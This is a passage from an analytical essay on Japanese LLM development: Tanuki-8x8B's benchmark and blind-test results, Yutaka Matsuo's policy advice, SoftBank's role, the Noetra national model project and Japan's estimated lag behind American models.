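Scores from different set-ups can vary far more. GPT-4o gets 8.6 in the team's table but only 7.29 in a National Institute of Informatics report on the institute's LLM-jp-4 models, which scored 7.54 and 7.82. Comparing that 7.29 with Tanuki's score in the team's table would make GPT-4o look barely better than Tanuki.

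Another problem is that an LLM chose the answers Tanuki should imitate, and an LLM then marked the test. The team's judging instructions even follow the paper that introduced MT-Bench. LLM judges share certain biases, such as favoring long and orderly answers, so some of Tanuki's score may come from having learned to match those biases.

### The blind comparison

Because automatic scores can differ from users' impressions, the team also had people compare the models. Between 19 and 24 August 2024, raters put their own questions to two randomly chosen models at a time and picked the better answer without knowing which model had written it. According to the press release, the evaluation covered 13 models and more than 2,000 dialogues.

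The team ranked the models by the Bradley-Terry method, which gives each model a rating and assumes that the difference between two ratings determines how often one beats the other. On the scale commonly used for such comparisons:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A computer then looks for the ratings that make the observed results most probable. Only differences count, so the team fixed Tanuki-8B at 1000.

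| Model | Blind-test rating | Japanese MT-Bench | Nejumi 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1178 | 8.6 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1173 | 8.7 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1128 | 7.9 | 0.73 |
| **Tanuki-8×8B** | **1099** | **7.1** | **0.57** |
| GPT-4o mini | 1086 | 8.3 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1070 | 7.6 | 0.70 |
| Calm3-22B | 1067 | 6.9 | 0.65 |
| PLaMo-100B | 1002 | – | – |
| **Tanuki-8B** | **1000** | **6.6** | **0.52** |
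| Karakuri 8x7B | 948 | 5.8 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3-ELYZA-JP-8B | 945 | 6.1 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3-Swallow-70B | 906 | 6.2 | 0.65 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 893 | 6.8 | 0.58 |

GPT-4o is rated 79 points above Tanuki-8×8B, so under the Elo formula GPT-4o should win about 61 per cent of the time. Tanuki should beat GPT-3.5 Turbo 77 per cent of the time.

Tanuki-8×8B's fourth place is uncertain. It took part in 382 comparisons, so the standard error is roughly 18 points on its rating and about 25 to 30 on the difference between its rating and a neighbour's. Gemini 1.5 Pro is 29 points ahead and Calm3-22B is 32 behind, so Tanuki's true place could be anywhere from third to seventh. The press release puts it in the same band as GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Calm3-22B.

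The other weakness is that the raters were the developers and members of the laboratory's LLM community, which a larger sample would not fix. People who have spent months reading a model's answers can often recognise its style even when its name is hidden. The raters also chose the questions, and probably asked about things they had built the model to do well. The conference slides include warnings about both the developers' involvement and the small sample. They also mention a later trial, open to the public from October to December, but it added only about 500 comparisons.

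The human and automatic results differ most for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which equals Tanuki on Nejumi and nearly equals it on MT-Bench, but which the raters ranked last. The laboratory's explanation is that foreign models tend to answer formally, while Tanuki's answers are sympathetic and in natural Japanese. That may well be true, and this style would be a real advantage in a product, but it is also the kind of quality that a model's own developers are most likely to reward.

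The two adaptations of Meta's Llama 3 show a similar split. ELYZA's version, with only 8 billion parameters, scores higher than Tanuki-8×8B on Nejumi (0.62 to 0.57) but is far behind it in the blind test. Tanuki is therefore better at what its builders aimed for but worse overall. This only weakly supports training from scratch, since a team could fine-tune an adapted model on the same synthetic conversations.

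Other GENIAC results depend on the choice of test in the same way. METI's presentation lists among the successes an unnamed 100-billion-parameter model, built from scratch, that surpassed GPT-4o in Japanese. It may be PLaMo-100B, from Preferred Networks and its subsidiary Preferred Elements, since METI's *Challengers Taking on Generative AI to Shape the Future* (2025) confirms that they built a model of that size in the first cycle. In Tanuki's blind test, PLaMo-100B finished 176 points behind GPT-4o.

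### After August 2024

In their May 2025 paper, Nishizawa and colleagues put Tanuki-8×8B on a par with GPT-3.5 and at the forefront of Japanese models, a weaker claim than the blind test might have allowed. By that assessment, Matsuo's prediction came true. Japan had a model at about the level of GPT-3.5 in Japanese conversation 21 months after ChatGPT appeared, within the one to two years he had named, and with less compute than GPT-3 had needed. However, OpenAI had already released the more advanced GPT-4o by then.

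Tanuki led Japanese models only briefly. In the slides' list of MT-Bench scores from March 2025, Tanuki has 7.23, behind a new Swallow model adapted from Llama 3.1 (7.95) and the startup Stockmark's 100-billion-parameter model (8.0). Calm3-22B, released six weeks before Tanuki, also scores higher, at 7.4, though it was behind Tanuki in the Tanuki team's own table. The far larger LLM-jp-3, with 172 billion parameters, scores only 6.53, so size and money did not determine the ranking.

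The laboratory kept the contest format. In 2025, 358 people aged 16 to 70 competed in 12 teams, using Nvidia H100 chips, as part of a NEDO project on medical models. They published 15 models and, by June 2026, 81 articles, according to NEDO's *GENIAC-PRIZE テーマ2人材育成説明会* (2026). One participant's account, *【松尾研LLMコンペ】HLEスコア向上のための高難易度数学データ合成パイプライン構築録* (2025), describes making synthetic mathematics problems to fine-tune an existing model and raise its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions.

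The next contest, for students aged 12 to 29, comes under GENIAC itself and has compute worth about 400 million yen. NEDO scheduled the qualifying round for November and December 2026, with 17 teams of about 20 people. The teams use LLMs to write code that controls a simulated robot, and may fine-tune the models on programs that worked. The task suits beginners and fits the government's interest in robots, but it gives the students no practice in pre-training, which was what Tanuki's volunteers had most needed GENIAC's compute for.

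## Sovereign AI and reliance on American companies

In May 2024, while volunteers were still building Tanuki, Matsuo gave the AI Strategy Council a review of Japan's first year of AI policy. In his slides, he counted the arrival of American companies among the year's gains. OpenAI had just opened its first Asian office in Tokyo, and the heads of OpenAI and Meta had both visited. He also praised the state's AI budget, which had risen by 44 per cent to 164 billion yen, and its GPU subsidies, which covered between a third and a half of the main providers' spending on computing equipment.

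His April 2023 memorandum had already recommended using American services and building Japanese ones. The new part was his account of why the foreigners came. Japan has the third-largest number of ChatGPT users, its engineers are cheap by the standards of the G7, and its large companies have plenty of cash but have been slow to digitise. He put a figure on that last point by multiplying each country's GDP by the share of its companies that had not begun a digital transformation:

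Japan: $4.29 trillion × 0.517 ≈ $2.2 trillion

United States: $27.97 trillion × 0.214 ≈ $6.0 trillion

Japan's economy is about 15 per cent the size of America's, but by this measure its room for digitisation is 37 per cent as large. The measure is crude because it counts companies and not their output, so a village shop has the same weight as a carmaker. If the companies that lag behind are mostly small, the measure overstates the market.

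Even so, the inefficient industries where Matsuo hoped domestic developers would find their first customers also draw OpenAI to Tokyo. Foreign companies can also hire the engineers GENIAC trains, in which case the know-how stays in Japan but a foreign employer profits from it. Matsuo did not discuss this tension.

### A joint model with Singapore

In the same slides, Matsuo proposed that Japan build models with other countries. Singapore had planned an LLM for Southeast Asian languages in December 2023, with a budget of 70 million Singapore dollars (about 7.7 billion yen) over two years. Japan would contribute compute, developers and know-how, and the model would cover Japanese as well as Malay, Thai, Vietnamese and the other planned languages. The partners would then adapt the shared model to each country's laws and add safeguards, and companies would build applications on it for factories,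 banks and hospitals. Matsuo expected this to open the Southeast Asian market to Japanese firms, and suggested similar projects with India, the Middle East and Africa.

One objection to Matsuo's comparison with the car industry is that a weak domestic LLM has no sheltered market in which to improve. The proposal partly answers this, because a joint model would have a larger market, in languages that American developers had served less well. Its advantage would probably be narrow, however. Saito and colleagues found that reasoning carried over from English to Japanese but local knowledge hardly did. If the same is true of Thai and Malay, a joint model could lead on local facts and laws but would still trail in reasoning. At a November 2025 meeting that Matsuo chaired, the foreign ministry described a Japan–ASEAN initiative on AI that would train people and help companies expand abroad, but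 it did not mention a joint model.

### Applications and chips before models

Matsuo was more explicit about priorities in an undated slide for the 30th meeting of the New Capitalism council. He divided the industry into five layers (applications, LLMs, cloud servers, chip design and chip manufacturing) and marked applications and chip design as the areas to focus on. He noted that Japanese LLMs had not reached global size, although many organisations were preparing to develop them in earnest. Japan was gaining chip factories and was already strong in materials and equipment, but it lacked a strategy for finding customers for those factories. More chip design in Japan could provide those customers.

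The two layers Matsuo marked support each other, because a country that knows which applications it wants also knows which chips to design. In May 2024, he had advised starting chip design from the intended use, for instance in robots and cars, which have to run a model locally.

This partly extends his 2023 view. In the memorandum, he valued domestic models largely as a way to find new applications, so applications were already the goal. But his first request to the state was for compute to train models, and the slide no longer lists models among the priorities.

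Japanese hospitals use electronic records from different vendors in incompatible formats, and in May 2024 Matsuo called linking such systems one of the most important uses of LLMs. He reported that simple prompts could convert addresses and similar entries almost without trouble, and disease names to some extent. A hospital could do this with an existing foreign model. It might still want a Japanese model so that it could keep patient data in Japan and under its control, in which case a modest model might be good enough.

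### Statements since 2025

In slides for the communications ministry in April 2025, Matsuo described DeepSeek-R1, released that January by the Chinese company DeepSeek, as an open-source model on the level of OpenAI's o1. He drew no conclusion from it for Japan's strategy, although it bears directly on his argument. DeepSeek caught up with o1 within months, which is better evidence that followers have an advantage than anything the Japanese projects had produced. It also gave every Japanese company a strong, free model to adapt, which makes training from scratch harder to justify. His advice in the slides was about using AI, and he wanted regional companies to order custom systems from nearby start-ups because large IT vendors in Tokyo are expensive.

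Matsuo has chaired the government's current expert panel on AI strategy since its first meeting on 19 September 2025. The panel advises on the AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted that December and began to revise a few months later. In November 2025 he said that Japan had made the best moves so far but now needed a strategy with a clearer direction. He wanted public money spent on combining AI with existing industries and on the government's own use of AI. In April 2026 he asked for the revised plan to define Japan's relations with the United States, middle powers and the Global South separately. This fits his earlier proposal to Singapore and would manage reliance on America rather than end it.

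On 26 June 2026, Matsuo came closest to a statement on sovereign AI when he noted that many members had stressed its importance and the need for a strategy covering every layer of the industry. He was summing up the discussion as chair, so this is weak evidence of his own opinion. The minutes of these three meetings record no remark by him on DeepSeek or on Noetra, the national model project, though the last meeting took place four days before the industry ministry announced Noetra's funding.

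### Ties to Google and SoftBank

Matsuo's position is consistent with his ties to both Japanese and American organizations. The Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab and Google have set up an "LLM Endowed Chair" for research on large language models and training people to apply them. In June 2024, they also announced a partnership to build generative AI for local problems in all 47 prefectures by 2027.

Matsuo has sat on SoftBank Group's board since 2019, and the biography he presented in April 2025 still listed the position. In February 2025 the group agreed to set up a joint venture with OpenAI to sell its services to Japanese companies. SoftBank Corp., the group's telecoms company, is also one of the main companies behind Noetra. Matsuo's slides for a May 2024 talk to foreign journalists listed his directorship at the start and included a page on the group's plan to invest up to 10 trillion yen in AI chips,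 data centres and power generation.

SoftBank therefore stands to gain from his advice both to use American models and to build Japanese ones. None of his council papers shows that this influenced him, but it is a good reason to judge the advice by the evidence for it rather than by his authority.

### Noetra

On 30 June 2026 the industry ministry announced 387.3 billion yen in aid for a Japanese foundation model to control robots, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (2026). This covers the first of five years, and the ministry plans to give more. The first year's aid is 46 times what GENIAC's first cycle paid to all its recipients. CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) puts the whole investment at around 6 billion US dollars, or roughly a trillion yen. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic now spends that much on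 compute and infrastructure in less than two months.

Noetra's core members are SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda, and 44 companies and organisations have invested, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). Its engineers come on loan from these members, from AIST and from Preferred Networks. The participants include Matsuo Institute, Inc., but the announcement does not describe its relation to Matsuo.

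Despite the emphasis on robots, Noetra plans to start in fiscal 2026 with a language model that reasons, follows instructions and has an advanced command of Japanese. It plans to follow this with a multimodal model that also processes images, video and sound by fiscal 2028, and one that understands space and physical properties by fiscal 2030. NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業* gives AIST a separate research track on theory and model design. The partners will release the trained parameters within Japan during the project so that other companies can adapt them.

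Matsuo had proposed something similar for robots in May 2024. He wanted Japan to lead in building a platform where companies pool records of what their robots did and sensed. Developers would train models on the pooled data, other companies would use the models to control their machines, and those machines would send back more data. His evidence came from RT-X, a project in which Google DeepMind and 21 research institutions, including his laboratory, combined more than a million recorded episodes from 22 types of robot. Models trained on the combined data worked to some extent across different robot bodies and did better than models trained on each institution's data separately. Noetra likewise intends to improve its model every year with data from manufacturers, though no source credits Matsuo with the idea.

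Set against his three requests of 2023, the project gives a mixed picture:

- **Compute.** He asked for tens of billions of yen or more. Nvidia (2026) is to supply 27,500 of its Rubin GPUs, four and a half times as many as ABCI 3.0 has and of a much newer design. Construction should start in April 2027 and operation in June 2028. Until then, Noetra will use the machines of Japanese providers.
- **Data.** He asked for text from the broadcaster NHK and the National Diet Library. Noetra is to use factory data. The older request was still open in November 2025, when the Digital Agency was only considering work with the library and the AI minister, Kimi Onoda, wondered how models could learn from material that exists only on paper.
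- **Competition.** He wanted several developers to compete, with the state gradually concentrating its money on those who had proved themselves. Noetra does concentrate the money, but it brings rivals together before any contest between them. NEC, SoftBank and Preferred Networks have all built LLMs of their own, and now they contribute to one.

The last difference matters most for learning. Tanuki's organisers could compare seven teams and let the best one continue. The managers of a single national project have no such comparison, so they will find it harder to tell whether poor results come from a bad method or a hard problem. The ministry could provide a comparison by testing the other GENIAC recipients' models and Noetra's on the same tasks.

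### How much has to be Japanese

The official case for Noetra begins with Japan's dependence on foreign AI models. NEDO says the country's specialised models are built on foreign ones, which widens its digital trade deficit. Noetra's chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, who left SoftBank to run it, calls the project a "last chance" for Japan (Stan, 2026, *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan*).

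In June 2026, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, a member of the panel that Matsuo chairs, warned of the risk to national security if another country cut off Japan's access to AI. He also expected payments abroad to grow sharply, because AI services cost about ten times as much as earlier cloud services. Five months before the April meeting, Yosuke Okada, who runs the AI company ABEJA, had warned that information could leak through foreign models and suggested that the government choose among several models based on how sensitive the work is. The government's trial of Gennai, an AI platform for its own staff, had begun by April 2026 and would be a natural place to try Japanese models.

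Okada nevertheless considers it unrealistic to do everything in Japan. In June he asked the government to decide which areas the country must secure itself and which it can leave to allies. Ren Ito, a co-founder of the Tokyo company Sakana AI, agreed that not everything has to be domestic and described access to several models as a form of deterrence. A supplier can gain power over its customers by threatening to withdraw its service, but if Japanese users can switch to another model at a tolerable loss, the threat is weak and the supplier has less reason to make it. Both Kitano's employer and Ito's company have invested in Noetra, so Ito's view is more significant because it limits how much his company's own project has to achieve.

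Ito's argument also helps clarify how good a domestic model must be to provide security, a question Matsuo left open in 2023. A fallback model has to keep hospitals, ministries and factories working through an interruption, which it can do without matching the best American model. A replacement for everyday use has to satisfy people who could choose the best model, which is far harder and probably beyond Noetra's budget. The fallback role fits well with Matsuo's combination of American and Japanese models, but it does not support his hope that domestic models will succeed commercially.

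The project aims for independence but still relies on Nvidia. Even so, Noetra's own machine is safer than the American clouds on which GENIAC's teams trained their models. An American company can switch off an online service within minutes, whereas a ban on chip exports would stop only new deliveries. The GPUs already in a Japanese data centre would keep running until they wore out or became outdated. That would give Japan some years to find another supplier, though no Japanese company yet offers chips equal to Nvidia's.

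### Measuring the lag

Matsuo's claim that Japan could follow technology one to two years old is the easiest part of his argument to check. His May 2024 slides date the release of ChatGPT to 30 November 2022 and the announcement of GPT-4o to 13 May 2024. Two Japanese models then give the following lags:

| Japanese model | American model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Tanuki-8×8B, August 2024 | GPT-3.5, released with ChatGPT | 21 months |
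| LLM-jp-4, April 2026 | GPT-4o | 23 months |

Both gaps are only just within two years. The first is about 18 months if counted from March 2023, when OpenAI began selling developers access to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version used in Tanuki's tests. The second is based on results such as the National Institute of Informatics' own Japanese MT-Bench scores, in which its LLM-jp-4 models beat GPT-4o.

Both numbers are uncertain because when one model "matches" another depends on the test. If PLaMo-100B is the model that METI credits with surpassing GPT-4o in Japanese, the lag was only about three months, but raters in Tanuki's blind test placed PLaMo-100B far below GPT-4o. Developers report the tests on which their models do well, so published lags tend to be the shortest that any test would show.

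Equalling an old model, even in a fair comparison, does little to show how far a model is from the newest ones. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT, so by the time Tanuki equalled GPT-3.5, OpenAI had been selling something better for 17 months. Conversation tests also leave out much of what the leading models have gained since. In slides from April 2025, a year before LLM-jp-4 appeared, Matsuo cited a study that tested o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on the entrance examination for the University of Tokyo's medical course, which is among the hardest in Japan. They scored 374 and 369 out of 550, and the pass mark was 368.7. Japanese MT-Bench has little room to show such an advance. It also doesn't test agents, which search the web and carry out long tasks on their own. In the same slides, Matsuo named agents as one of the two fields where he expected most new applications.

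At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates, a lag of 23 months leaves a model with about a twenty-second of the compute that the leaders now use:

5^(23/12) ≈ 22

Noetra's machine should narrow that gap, but it will arrive late. Grok 4's training run would occupy ABCI 3.0 for more than six years. Noetra's machine could repeat it in about 17 months even if its Rubin chips were no faster than ABCI's, and they are much faster, so a few months is more realistic. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and will be almost three years old when the machine starts work in June 2028. Unless better methods greatly reduce the compute Noetra needs, or Noetra finds enough elsewhere in Japan before then, it will reach that scale at least a year later than Matsuo's range allows.
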